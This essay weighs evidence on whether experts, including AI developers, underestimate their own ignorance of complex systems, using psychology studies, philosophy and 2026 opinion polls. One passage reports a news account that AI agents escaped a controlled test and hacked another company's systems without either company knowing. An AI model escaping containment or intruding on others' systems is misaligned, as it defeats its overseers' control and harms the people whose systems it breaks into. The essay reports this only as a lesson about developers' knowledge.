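# Whether experts underestimate how much they do not know about complex systems

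## The belief and the terms needed to test it

Psychologists, philosophers and risk researchers study how well experts know the limits of their own knowledge. The question matters because other people act on what experts tell them and can seldom check it.

Many people suspect that experts underestimate how much they don't know, at least about complex systems such as an economy, an ecosystem, the human body or a large AI model. Their reasoning is roughly that the more anyone learns about such a system, the more they find they don't understand, so a person who claims to understand it is probably fooling themselves. They conclude that companies building very powerful AI should be slower to release it than those companies think they need to be.

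That is four claims run together:

- A: Learning about a system reveals gaps in one's knowledge of it.
- B: People who think they understand a system are overconfident.
- C: Complexity makes this overconfidence worse.
- D: Developers should therefore deploy powerful AI with more caution than they themselves think necessary. (Deployment means putting an AI system to use on real tasks, inside a company or in public.)

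Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. A is about how one person changes over time, while B compares what a person believes with the facts at a single moment. A complex system surely leaves more to be ignorant of, but C is true only if experts' doubts don't increase to match. An expert who knew there was more to be ignorant of, and doubted herself correspondingly more, would be no more overconfident than an expert on a simpler system.

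D doesn't follow from A, B and C alone. Developers might underestimate their ignorance but still have left a wide enough safety margin, or waiting might have drawbacks that they have also underestimated. D could also be right even if A, B and C are all false, for instance if developers judge the risks accurately but would bear only a small part of the harm.

### Why A and B seem to conflict

If learning shows people the gaps in their knowledge, experts should be the least overconfident, because they have learned the most. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, turned this reasoning into hypotheses. Researchers with a doctorate should rate their own ignorance, out of everything there is to know in their field, higher than first-year students rate theirs. They should also give a lower figure for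 how much of the field anyone at all knows. The three psychologists knew of no earlier study that had tested the idea, though people often repeat it.

The same paper contains a version of B. Summarising earlier research on confidence, Hansson and colleagues write that experts and novices alike fail to recognise their own ignorance in many contexts. They add that researchers dispute the reasons for overconfidence and that direct comparisons of experts with novices have given mixed results, so the summary supports B to some extent but does not prove it.

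A and B are compatible because they concern different quantities. In an example with invented numbers, an engineering student fails to understand 200 things that matter to a power grid's safety. She can name 5 of them and guesses that there are 10 in all. Fifteen years later, as an engineer on that grid, she has worked out 50 of the 200, so 150 remain. She can now name 60 of those and guesses that there are 80 in all. Claim A is true of her because she sees twelve times as many gaps as she used to. Claim B is also true of her because her guess is 70 too low. Her error has shrunk from 190, which is a good reason to trust her over a student, but she still underestimates how much she does not understand.

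So a study that only asks people how much they don't know can test A but not B. Hansson and colleagues say that they did not investigate whether anyone's rating was accurate. They also quote writers who hold a stronger form of A, in which perceived ignorance grows at least in proportion to knowledge. Even that would not refute B, because people's estimates of their ignorance can grow in proportion to their knowledge and still be far too low.

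A might also be false in some cases. David Dunning, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, described one in a talk printed in Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* He and his colleagues asked students on a psychology and law course whether they were familiar with certain legal concepts, which the researchers had made up. By the end of the semester, 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class that had not taken the course. Psychologists call this overclaiming. The students were not experts after one semester, but the course seems to have made it harder for them to see where their knowledge ended, which is the opposite of what A predicts.

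### Where the idea comes from

The most famous source is Plato's *Apology*, his account of the trial of Socrates in Athens in 399 BC. A friend of Socrates has asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone is wiser than Socrates, and the priestess has answered that no one is. Socrates finds this hard to believe and goes looking for a counterexample among the politicians, the poets and the craftsmen. The first politician he questions thinks he knows important things and doesn't. Socrates concludes that he himself is wiser by a small margin, because he does not think he knows what he does not know. (The popular version, "I know that I know nothing", is not in the text and is a much stronger statement.)

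Of the people in the story, the craftsmen are most like modern experts. Socrates grants that they know their crafts and that he doesn't. Their mistake is to think that skill in a craft makes them wise about other, larger matters. This version of B accepts that experts have real knowledge and places their overconfidence just outside their area of skill.

Confucius makes a related point in the *Analects*, where he tells a pupil that knowledge means recognising both what you know and what you don't. This recognition is now called metaknowledge. Both men value it, but neither passage contains claim A or implies that learning a subject also brings metaknowledge, and the craftsmen are evidence that it may not.

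A later image, which pictures knowledge as a circle of light surrounded by darkness, comes much closer to A. Many people credit it to Albert Einstein. Today in Science History's *Albert Einstein Quotes* lists the line "As our circle of knowledge expands, so does the circumference of darkness surrounding it" under his name without a source, though it gives a book and page, or a dated letter, for many other entries. The missing source doesn't prove that he never said it.

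He cannot have been the first, though, because Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and clergyman who discovered oxygen, used the image 98 years before Einstein was born. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Priestley* quotes him as writing that the larger the circle of light, "the greater is the boundary of the darkness by which it ...", and cites page ix of a 1781 preface. The preface is to the second volume of Priestley's *Experiments and observations relating to various branches of natural philosophy*, published between 1779 and 1786, and a note on the history site Revolutionary Players also dates that volume to 1781. Someone may have used the image before Priestley, since a collection of quotations can only show that the sentence existed by a certain date.

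Priestley meant the image as good news, not as a warning about overconfidence. According to Today in Science History, he added that more light should make us more thankful, because it gives us more to contemplate, and he looked forward to endless progress. He had made a similar remark in 1774, that finishing one discovery always brings an imperfect knowledge of others. The image supports A at most. Even there the geometry is awkward, since a circle's area grows faster than its edge. People who use the image to argue for B or D are adding a claim of their own.

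### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and calibration

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" famous at a press briefing in 2002. A known unknown is a question that a person knows they cannot answer, such as what a pending biopsy will show. An unknown unknown is a relevant fact or question that has not occurred to the person.

Both terms are relative to a person. In an example from Patton and Dunning, Dunning's team showed people a list of small nuisances, such as struggling with a can opener, bumping elbows at dinner and getting ink on a hand, and asked what connected them. Almost two-thirds of left-handers recognized that the answer was left-handedness, compared with one-third of right-handers. Most of the right-handers had presumably never asked themselves about these difficulties.

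The pair of terms leaves out a common kind of ignorance, the confident mistake. Dunning's team also asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. On average, people were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% correctly chose winter, fewer than the 25% expected from blind guessing among the four seasons. They had considered the question and thought they knew the answer because they had a misleading theory, presumably that summer is hot because the Sun is near.

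Researchers can measure mistakes like this one by looking at calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated person gives many answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. People who are 80% sure and 15% right are very badly calibrated, at least on that question.

Researchers can measure an expert's calibration only on questions that somebody has asked. She might be perfectly calibrated on all of them and still never have thought of the problem that makes a project fail. Hansson and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, whose builders underestimated the risk of an accident, as an example of how disastrous it can be to lack relevant knowledge without realising it. People can get such a risk wrong in at least two ways. They can consider a hazard and give it too low a probability, which is a failure of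 calibration, or they can leave a hazard off their list, which researchers cannot detect by scoring estimates for the hazards on it.

A complex system is one whose behaviour depends on many interacting parts, so that knowing each part is not enough to predict the whole. Motorway traffic is an example, because someone who understands every car and driver still can't say where the next jam will form. A mechanical clock also has many parts, but it is not a complex system, because someone who understands each wheel and how it meets its neighbours can predict what the hands will do.

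### Three kinds of overconfidence

The reference entry *Overconfidence* defines overconfidence as being more confident than one deserves to be. A person who is very sure and also right is not overconfident, so judging whether an expert is overconfident requires comparing the expert's confidence with results. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that psychologists had been using one word for three different comparisons.

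The first kind of overconfidence is overestimation, or thinking one did better than one did. A student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated his score. About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found were about overestimation. The second kind is overplacement, or ranking oneself too high compared with others. A student overplaces herself if she guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Only about 5% of the studies were about this, though there are more under the name "better-than-average effect". The third kind, which the remaining 31% were about, is overprecision, or being too sure that one's belief is accurate. When the belief is about a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, overprecision means giving too narrow a range. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain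 the answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

Moore and Healy found that overestimating one's own score and overrating oneself relative to others tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. In one study they cite, students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, though the other student probably wouldn't know the plants either.

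In their explanation, people can misjudge themselves without vanity, by reasoning correctly from unreliable information. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz is hard, and she and the average classmate both score 2. Afterwards she feels that she got about 2. She knows that such feelings are unreliable, so she moves her estimate part of the way back towards 5. She has even less information about her classmates, so she moves her estimate for them further back. If the difficulty of quizzes has a variance of 4, and individual skill and the error in her gut feeling each have a variance of 1, the best estimates under the rules of probability are 2.5 for herself and 3 for the others. She has therefore overestimated her score and underplaced herself. On an easy quiz where everybody scores 8, the same calculation gives 7.5 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates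 her score and overplaces herself.

This bears on claims B and C. An expert who meets a system that is harder than she expected will tend to overestimate how well she has understood it, even if she reasons perfectly, and she may also be too modest about how she compares with her colleagues. A modest manner is therefore poor evidence against B. Overplacement hardly matters for B, since an expert who thinks she knows her subject better than the public does is usually right. Overprecision matters more. Moore and Healy report that it is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence, and that asking the question differently changes how much of it appears but never produces the opposite error.

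One example shows how the terms fit together. A person answers 100 questions and says each time that she is 90% sure. She gets 70 right. Good calibration would have meant about 90, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck is not a plausible excuse. If her chance of being right really had been 90% each time, and the questions were independent of one another, her total would usually have landed within about 3 of 90, and 70 is nearly seven times that distance away. (If many of the questions depended on one mistaken assumption the excuse would be better, because a single error could then have cost her a lot of answers at once.)

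She recognized that she could be wrong. By saying 90%, she allowed for 10 wrong answers, but she gave 30. Suppose that a year earlier, on similar questions, she had said 99% each time and got 60 right. She would then have allowed for 1 wrong answer and given 40. Over the year she learned more and admitted more doubt, as A predicts, but still too little, as B predicts.

The example can't show which kind of overconfidence she has. Moore and Healy point out that being too sure a single answer is right is both overestimation and overprecision. They mention a question from an older study, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Being sure that one answer is wrong means being sure that the other is right, so nobody can be too sure of having got the question wrong. About 74% of the studies of overestimation tested confidence in single answers. Asking her how many answers she got right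 in the whole set would separate the two errors. If she says she is 90% sure that she got between 88 and 92 right, her score of 70 shows both. If she says between 60 and 64, she has underestimated her score and is still overprecise.

We also can't judge overplacement from the 70 right answers, because that would require her guess about other people's scores and the scores themselves. Because she gave the same figure every time, we can't tell whether she could have distinguished her right answers from her wrong ones, a separate skill that psychologists call resolution.

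## What the public thinks experts know

Pollsters could measure how many people believe claim B, that those who think they understand a system are overconfident, but they have mostly asked whether people trust experts. That question is broader, because people can distrust an expert for reasons unrelated to what the expert knows.

### Trust in scientists

Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries* (2025). They measured trust with twelve questions, three each on competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. The average was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which they call moderately high. Competence scored highest, at 4.02, and openness lowest, at 3.33. 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views.

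So a common view is that scientists know a lot and don't listen much. That is close to B, since someone who doesn't listen will miss gaps that others could have pointed out. But the openness questions covered accepting feedback, being transparent and attending to others' views. A scientist could ignore the public and still know exactly where her knowledge ends. None of the twelve questions was about metaknowledge, so we can't infer from the low openness score how many people think scientists lack it.

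People seem to value metaknowledge in scientists. *The Effect of Seeing Scientists as Intellectually Humble on Trust in Scientists and Their Research* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants in total. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs might be wrong. In the first study, 298 people rated scientists, and those who saw scientists as humbler also found them more trustworthy. That is only a correlation, so the next three studies (with 317, 369 and 371 people) were experiments in which participants read about a scientist described as high or low in intellectual humility. They trusted the humble scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research. The effect did not depend on the scientist's gender in one experiment, or on the scientist's race or ethnicity in another.

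In these three experiments, someone else vouched for the scientist's humility. A scientist who says "we aren't sure" on television tells her audience both that she is humble and that the answer is uncertain. The uncertainty might lower their belief in her research even if her humility raises their opinion of her. The fifth study, with 679 people, tested ways for scientists to convey humility themselves.

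The experiments also can't show whether the public's trust is well placed, because an expert can learn to sound humble.

### Trust in AI companies

US pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, mostly about harm, jobs and regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of adults in two waves, with 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% answered "too little" in the first wave and 68% in the second, a change small enough to be chance. Opinions of AI depended heavily on its use. In the first wave 57% expected it to have a good effect on medical research over the next ten years, while in the second 69% expected a bad effect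 on privacy and data security.

Other pollsters asked about the people in charge. Between 19 and 23 March, interviewers for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. In addition, 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. By the end of September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to a second Quinnipiac survey, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

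These numbers are about developers' motives and conduct, not about whether developers know what they are doing. A surgeon who recommends an unnecessary operation for the money may understand the operation perfectly. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities chose gaining power and replacing human workers as reasons. One theme in YouGov's open-ended interviews was the intentions of AI developers, including their profit motives and the need for them to explain their systems' limitations clearly. Someone who demands that a company explain its product's limitations is probably assuming that the company knows them.

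A few questions come closer to understanding and control:

- The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. Many lacked confidence in AI companies' ability to regulate themselves, and 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. A company can fail to regulate itself through ignorance, but also through greed or pressure from competitors.
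- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found, from 2,051 adults in mid-September, that most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Fear of a model acting alone implies some doubt about control, though perhaps about future models more than present ones.
- Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. They found that 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences. But unintended is not the same as unforeseen. Drug companies print side effects on the leaflet, and nobody intends those either.
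- Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, found Americans split on whether AI systems can be designed to make decisions in people's best interests. That is about what is possible for any designer, so it says little about what today's developers know.

None of these questions is directly about whether developers understand their systems or can control them. There is no such item in the detailed questions published for Annenberg, Wisconsin and Quinnipiac's March survey, or in the reported results of the other polls. A pollster could easily write one, for instance by asking whether the engineers who build a chatbot know why it gives the answers it does, and then whether those engineers think they know more about this than they do. The second question is needed because B is about the gap between what experts know and what they think they know. It is easy to find people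 who suspect such a gap, but until somebody asks, we don't know how common the suspicion is.

Support for claim D is much better documented. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose stopping development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down.

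But people can reach D without believing B. They may think developers are reckless, or they may agree with them. The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Someone who changed their mind after hearing that news was trusting the experts.

### What the public gets wrong about AI

The public is wrong about much of how AI works, and some of these errors probably lead people to overestimate what developers know. *How do people think AI works* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed public data from a survey of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% chose the correct explanation of how AI learns to write, which is that it learns from huge amounts of text. A third thought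 that programmers wrote down rules for how to write.

When asked how a chatbot answers a question, 28% of respondents correctly said that it guesses the next words from learned patterns. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly.

People who believe that AI follows written rules or scripts should expect its programmers to understand it very well, since they could read what they wrote. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed with a related claim about control, that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. About a third disagreed and the rest were neutral. If those who agreed learned how training works, they would presumably become less confident that developers understand these systems. The public's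 mistakes about AI therefore don't explain away the suspicion, and may be reducing it.

We should be careful with some of these numbers. Mishra's question about whether people know that AI makes things up was partly a vocabulary test, because it asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". Only 51% knew, and Mishra concludes that the other half don't know that AI makes things up, but 21% took the word literally and thought the AI was creating images in its mind. When Eom and colleagues described the behaviour without the jargon two months later, 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, though only 46.6% said they had heard people use the word "hallucinate" about AI.

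People's ratings of their own knowledge also depend on the wording of the question. Gallup found that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 45% chose "a great deal" or "a good amount" over "just some" or "hardly anything".

Researchers at Rutgers and Northeastern surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026, using quotas instead of a random sample. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48% right. Random guessing would average 50%, unless "not sure" was also an option. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%.

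Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that using AI appears to increase confidence considerably faster than knowledge. This resembles the case of the law students who, after a semester's course, claimed to know invented legal concepts. Comparing daily users with everyone else can't establish her claim, because people who already felt confident about AI may have adopted it sooner. The difference between 59 and 48 also doesn't measure overconfidence, since one number is a share of people and the other a share of answers. But if daily use taught people much about how AI works, daily users should have scored more than one point above the average.

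### How a layperson can judge an expert

A person who scores 48% on a quiz about AI can't inspect a developer's reasoning, but could still have good reason to doubt the developer. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied how a novice could judge which of two disagreeing experts is more likely to be right about a subject. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Whether an expert is right about how much she knows is a slightly different question, and each kind of evidence has to show more to answer it than to answer Goldman's.

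Goldman called a statement esoteric if only specialists can judge whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can too. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something from a debate, for example if one expert answers every objection and the other can't, but he warned that a smooth performance may only reflect skill at debating.

A novice can follow one important argument about AI. A training process, rather than a developer, produces the billions of numbers that serve as a chatbot's rules, and people can make something without understanding it. They brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. This is a good reason to ask whether developers understand their systems, but it doesn't settle the question, because developers may have studied the systems since training them. It also doesn't show whether they overestimate what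 they have learned.

It is natural to think that a claim is more likely to be true if many experts make it. Goldman argued that this depends on whether they reached their views at least partly independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word.

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose a researcher would say "nobody understands these systems well" with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Hearing one researcher say so doubles the odds that it is true. Hearing five who worked it out separately doubles the odds five times, multiplying them by 32, which raises a listener's confidence from 50% to 97%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the odds double only once, and the listener's confidence should rise only to 67%.

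AI researchers are between these extremes, since they do their own experiments but also read the same papers, and many work for the same few companies. Agreement is also weaker evidence when a company's employees all say that its product is safe.

A doctorate in machine learning or a job at a leading company is good evidence that someone can build AI systems, because the people who award degrees and jobs can judge that skill. These credentials are much weaker evidence that someone can judge the limits of their own knowledge, because hardly any examiner tests for that. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates finds that craftsmen who are skilled at their trades wrongly think they are also wise about other important matters. A layperson therefore has good reason to believe a developer over a neighbour about how a model works, but less reason to accept the developer's estimate of how much about the model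 remains unknown.

**Interests.** Novices are fairly good at noticing when someone has a financial reason to say something, and companies that make money from AI have an obvious reason to say they understand it. Goldman pointed out that when a whole group of experts shares a bias, their agreement is also weaker evidence. But interests mainly cast doubt on what people say, while B is about what they believe. A company that hides a gap it knows about is dishonest, not overconfident. Interests support B only if they affect beliefs, for instance if people whose salaries depend on a product stop looking for its faults.

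Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. The Straits Times reports that a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly quit his job over concerns that AI could wipe out humanity. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Someone who gives up a job to issue a warning is probably sincere. Warnings from company leaders are harder to interpret, because saying that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Warning that something is dangerous also doesn't mean admitting ignorance about it, since people can understand dangerous things well.

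When developers do admit ignorance, they give laypeople strong evidence that gaps exist, because they know the systems and would rather not have to admit it. But the admission is also evidence against B, at least for those gaps, because the developers have noticed them. To support B, a layperson needs to find cases where developers were confident and wrong.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best source of evidence, because novices can sometimes check a claim later that they couldn't check when the expert made it. A novice can't calculate when the next eclipse will happen, for example, but can see whether one occurs on the day an astronomer predicted.

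The Straits Times reports that during a controlled test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped and hacked into another company's systems, and at first neither company knew. A layperson can see, without understanding neural networks, that OpenAI didn't know something important about its own test.

It is less clear that OpenAI was overconfident. One escape would be compatible with good calibration if its staff had thought the chance was 5%, but very strong evidence of overconfidence if they had thought it was one in a million. We would also need to know how many similar tests went as expected, because the news tends to cover failures. Anyone who wants to judge developers by their record should ask them to publish numerical predictions before tests and releases, and then check the results. Goldman's method requires forecasts as clear as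 the astronomer's, and a general assurance that a system is safe is too vague to score.

### Whether the doubters overrate themselves

There is evidence that people who reject expert opinion are often overconfident. In *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues*, Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) reported five studies on subjects where scientists largely agree, such as vaccines, genetically modified food and evolution, and on attitudes to COVID-19 measures. The strongest opponents of the scientific consensus scored lowest on factual questions about science but rated their own understanding of the issue highest. In one study, participants could bet money on scoring above average, and stronger opponents did worse on their bets. This suggests that they believed their self-ratings and weren't just expressing an attitude.

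These results are a serious objection to using B as a general rule. "Experts know less than they think" can be said about any field, and a person who relied on it alone would have wrongly doubted vaccines. Feeling that one has seen through the experts is also poor evidence, since many of the people with the lowest scores seem to feel that way. The suspicion is useful only if it rests on facts about the particular field, such as its record of failed predictions.

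The objection is weaker for AI developers. Light and colleagues chose issues with a substantial consensus so that they could count opponents as mistaken. There is no comparable consensus that developers understand their systems well, and some developers doubt it themselves. The studies also don't show that overrating one's knowledge causes opposition, because the opposition might come first and make people feel better informed. Self-ratings and quiz scores have no common unit, and comparing them can produce a false pattern of overconfidence for statistical reasons.

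A similar pattern appears in Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% thought its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Half of the first group were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of the second. Quinnipiac didn't test anyone's knowledge, so AI's critics may have known more, rather than being overconfident in the way Light and colleagues describe. Much of the gap in views about leaders also arises because 69% of those who said they knew hardly anything replied that they didn't know enough to judge.

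Even if a test proved that critics overrate their understanding of neural networks, they could still be right that the engineers have missed something. The test would show only that the critics' confidence is poor evidence about the engineers. The way to find out whether the critics are right is to examine the engineers' predictions.

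## Whether learning makes people more aware of what they do not know

Hansson and colleagues tested a version of the claim that learning reveals gaps in one's knowledge on 380 researchers and 401 students at Swedish universities, all in history, medicine, physics or psychology. Everyone rated how much they knew of everything there is to know in 18 branches of their own discipline, including things not yet discovered. The researchers gave themselves higher ratings than the students did, whereas the claim implies that they would give themselves lower ones.

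### What researchers and students say they know

In the first of two studies, 239 researchers and 207 students answered a question about how much of each area they did *not* know. The answer scale ran from "No knowledge" at 0% to "All knowledge" at 100%, and Hansson and colleagues treat the averages, 29.7% for researchers and 18.8% for students, as amounts of knowledge. On that reading, researchers thought they lacked about 70% of what there is to know, and students about 81%. The published results label these averages "own ignorance", so a reader could easily mistake them for support for claim A.

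The awkward wording of the negative question probably doesn't explain the result, though some people may have misread it. In the second study, 141 other researchers and 194 other students rated how much they *did* know. The researchers averaged 25.9% and the students 16.2%.

The psychologists had also expected researchers to give lower estimates than students of how much of their discipline is known to anyone. Researchers put this share at 47.9% and students at 42.9% in the first study, and at 44.6% and 47.6% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. The one exception was physics in the first study, where researchers gave a significantly higher estimate than students (51.3% versus 35.6%), the opposite of the prediction.

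Two other results fit claim A better. Physicists and physics students thought that people know less about physics (41.7%) than about the other three disciplines (51.8%), and the second study found a similar gap. Unlike the main comparison, this one isn't affected if researchers and students use the scale differently, because the same people made both ratings. But the gap was small in medicine and psychology, and historians in the first study rated their own discipline as better known than the others. Researchers also agreed slightly less than students with statements such as "Scientists can ultimately get to the truth" (2.5 against 2.7 in the first study and 2.5 against 2.9 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 5).

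Only about 20% of the people invited completed the questionnaire, and those who did may not have been typical. The researchers were also much older, averaging 51 against 24 or 25 for the students. Age alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the two groups gave themselves similar ratings for disciplines other than their own. A more serious problem is that claim A is about how a person changes, but nobody followed the students through their careers. The few students who become researchers may have rated themselves highly from the start.

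The ratings are hard to believe. Going by the ratio of the averages in the first study, students claimed to know 44% of what anyone knows about their discipline after studying it for about a year, and researchers claimed to know 62%, across 18 branches of it. The figures in the second study are 34% and 58%. Hansson and colleagues suggest that at least the students' estimates are inflated. They also suggest that researchers may have based their high ratings on thinking of themselves as experts rather than on a review of what they don't know.

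### Shares and amounts

Even if the ratings were sincere, they would refute only the strong form of claim A, which Hansson and colleagues quote from the sociologist Matthias Gross. In this form, perceived ignorance grows at least in proportion to knowledge, so the share of the field that people think they know should stay the same or fall as they learn. The researchers reported knowing a larger share than the students reported, which counts against Gross's claim.

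But the amount that someone thinks they don't know can rise even as it becomes a smaller share of what they think there is to know. Suppose a student knows 1 unit of her discipline, however we measure it, and thinks this is 18.8% of what there is to know. She then thinks the discipline contains 5.3 units, of which she lacks 4.3. A researcher who knows 10 units and thinks this is 29.7% of the total thinks the discipline contains 33.7 units, of which he lacks 23.7. He thinks he lacks a smaller share of the discipline than she does, but the amount he thinks he lacks is more than five times as large.

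The figure of 10 is invented, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. With these averages, and with those in the second study, the researcher perceives more ignorance than the student whenever he knows more than about 1.8 times as much as she does. Someone who has done research for twenty years surely knows more than 1.8 times as much as a first-year student.

The survey is therefore compatible with the weaker form of claim A, but it is not evidence for it, because people who rated dozens of areas in steps of 10% were probably not comparing what they knew with a mental picture of the whole. A better test would count the gaps that people can name.

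### Who asks questions

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, did something close to that. The idea came from a seminar on computing techniques meant for beginners. The beginners asked few questions, while the more expert programmers had many and eventually dominated the discussion. (The idea and the work were Naomi Miyake's, according to Norman, who was her adviser.)

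They predicted that people ask the most questions when the material is a little beyond them. Someone who knows far too little has no framework for forming a question, and someone who already understands the material has nothing to ask.

The participants in the experiment were 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of one editor. Everyone then read a manual for a different editor, one or two sentences at a time, and said every thought and question aloud. Half of the trained students and half of the untrained students read an easy manual that began with concrete examples, and the rest read a technical one that began with abstract concepts. The experimenter never answered questions, so that nobody got extra information.

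Some people simply talk more than others. Miyake and Norman therefore also recorded how many questions each person asked about the rules of an unfamiliar board game, and used that number to adjust the scores. The averages were:

| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, questions asked | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained students, questions asked | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| Novices, adjusted score | 2.8 | 1.5 |
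| Trained students, adjusted score | 0.9 | 2.2 |

On the hard manual, the trained students asked more questions than the novices, as claim A predicts. Their training had made the remaining gaps in their understanding of the new editor easier to see. Novices with the hard manual turned back to earlier pages about twice as often as those with the easy one, so they weren't just bored. Miyake and Norman concluded that these novices were trying to understand but did not know what to ask.

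This part of the result depends on the adjustment, which made a difference because the novices with the hard manual happened to be the most talkative group during the board game. The raw difference on the hard manual was only 2.9 questions, which could easily be chance in groups of 15 whose members typically differed by about 10. Correcting for talkativeness is reasonable, but an experiment that showed the same pattern in the raw numbers would be more convincing. The evidence for the other half of the pattern is strong, because on the easy manual the novices asked three times as many questions as the trained students.

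Learning reduced the number of questions when the material stayed easy, which is a reason for caution about relying on claim A. An engineer who has run the same plant on the same settings for twenty years may have stopped asking questions about it because nothing she meets is new. Her silence would be a fair sign that she understands the plant's normal operation, but we could learn little from it about how the plant behaves in conditions she has never met.

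### Circles, trees and globes

If we take Priestley's image of a circle of light surrounded by darkness literally, the number of questions a person sees grows with the square root of her knowledge. Let the area of the circle be what she knows and its edge be the questions she can state but not answer. A circle of radius *r* has an area of π*r*² and an edge of 2π*r*, so multiplying the radius by ten gives her a hundred times the knowledge but only ten times as many questions.

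Claim A is true in this picture because the learner sees more gaps as she learns. But she sees fewer gaps for each thing she knows, so Gross's stronger form of the claim is false.

The result is different if questions branch like a tree. If a learner starts with one question and each answer raises two more, the number of open questions grows as fast as the number of answered ones. After 100 answers she has 101 open questions, and after 400 she has 401. More generally, if each answer raises *k* new questions, she has 1 + (*k* − 1)*n* open questions after *n* answers. If *k* is exactly 1, the list never gets longer, and if *k* averages less than 1, she eventually runs out of questions.

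The circle and the tree are less different than they seem, because a circle has only two dimensions. A ball with eight times the volume has four times the surface area. In *d* dimensions, the frontier grows as knowledge raised to the power (*d* − 1)/*d*, so it is nearly proportional to knowledge when *d* is large. In ten dimensions, four times the knowledge gives about 3.5 times the frontier. A subject that people can extend in many independent directions should therefore behave much like a tree.

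The circle suits fields where each answer fills in part of a fixed territory, such as surveying a coastline or listing the plants of a valley. Even there, it is accurate only early on, because the territory is finite. A circle spreading across a globe has its longest edge when it covers half the surface. The edge then shrinks, and at 90% coverage it is as short as it was at 10%. An explorer in 1500 could have listed few uncharted coasts because most were still unknown to him, and a satellite operator today could list few because few remain.

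The tree suits fields where an answer lets people ask questions that nobody could have stated before. For example, biologists couldn't ask how a cell repairs a broken strand of DNA until they knew DNA's structure.

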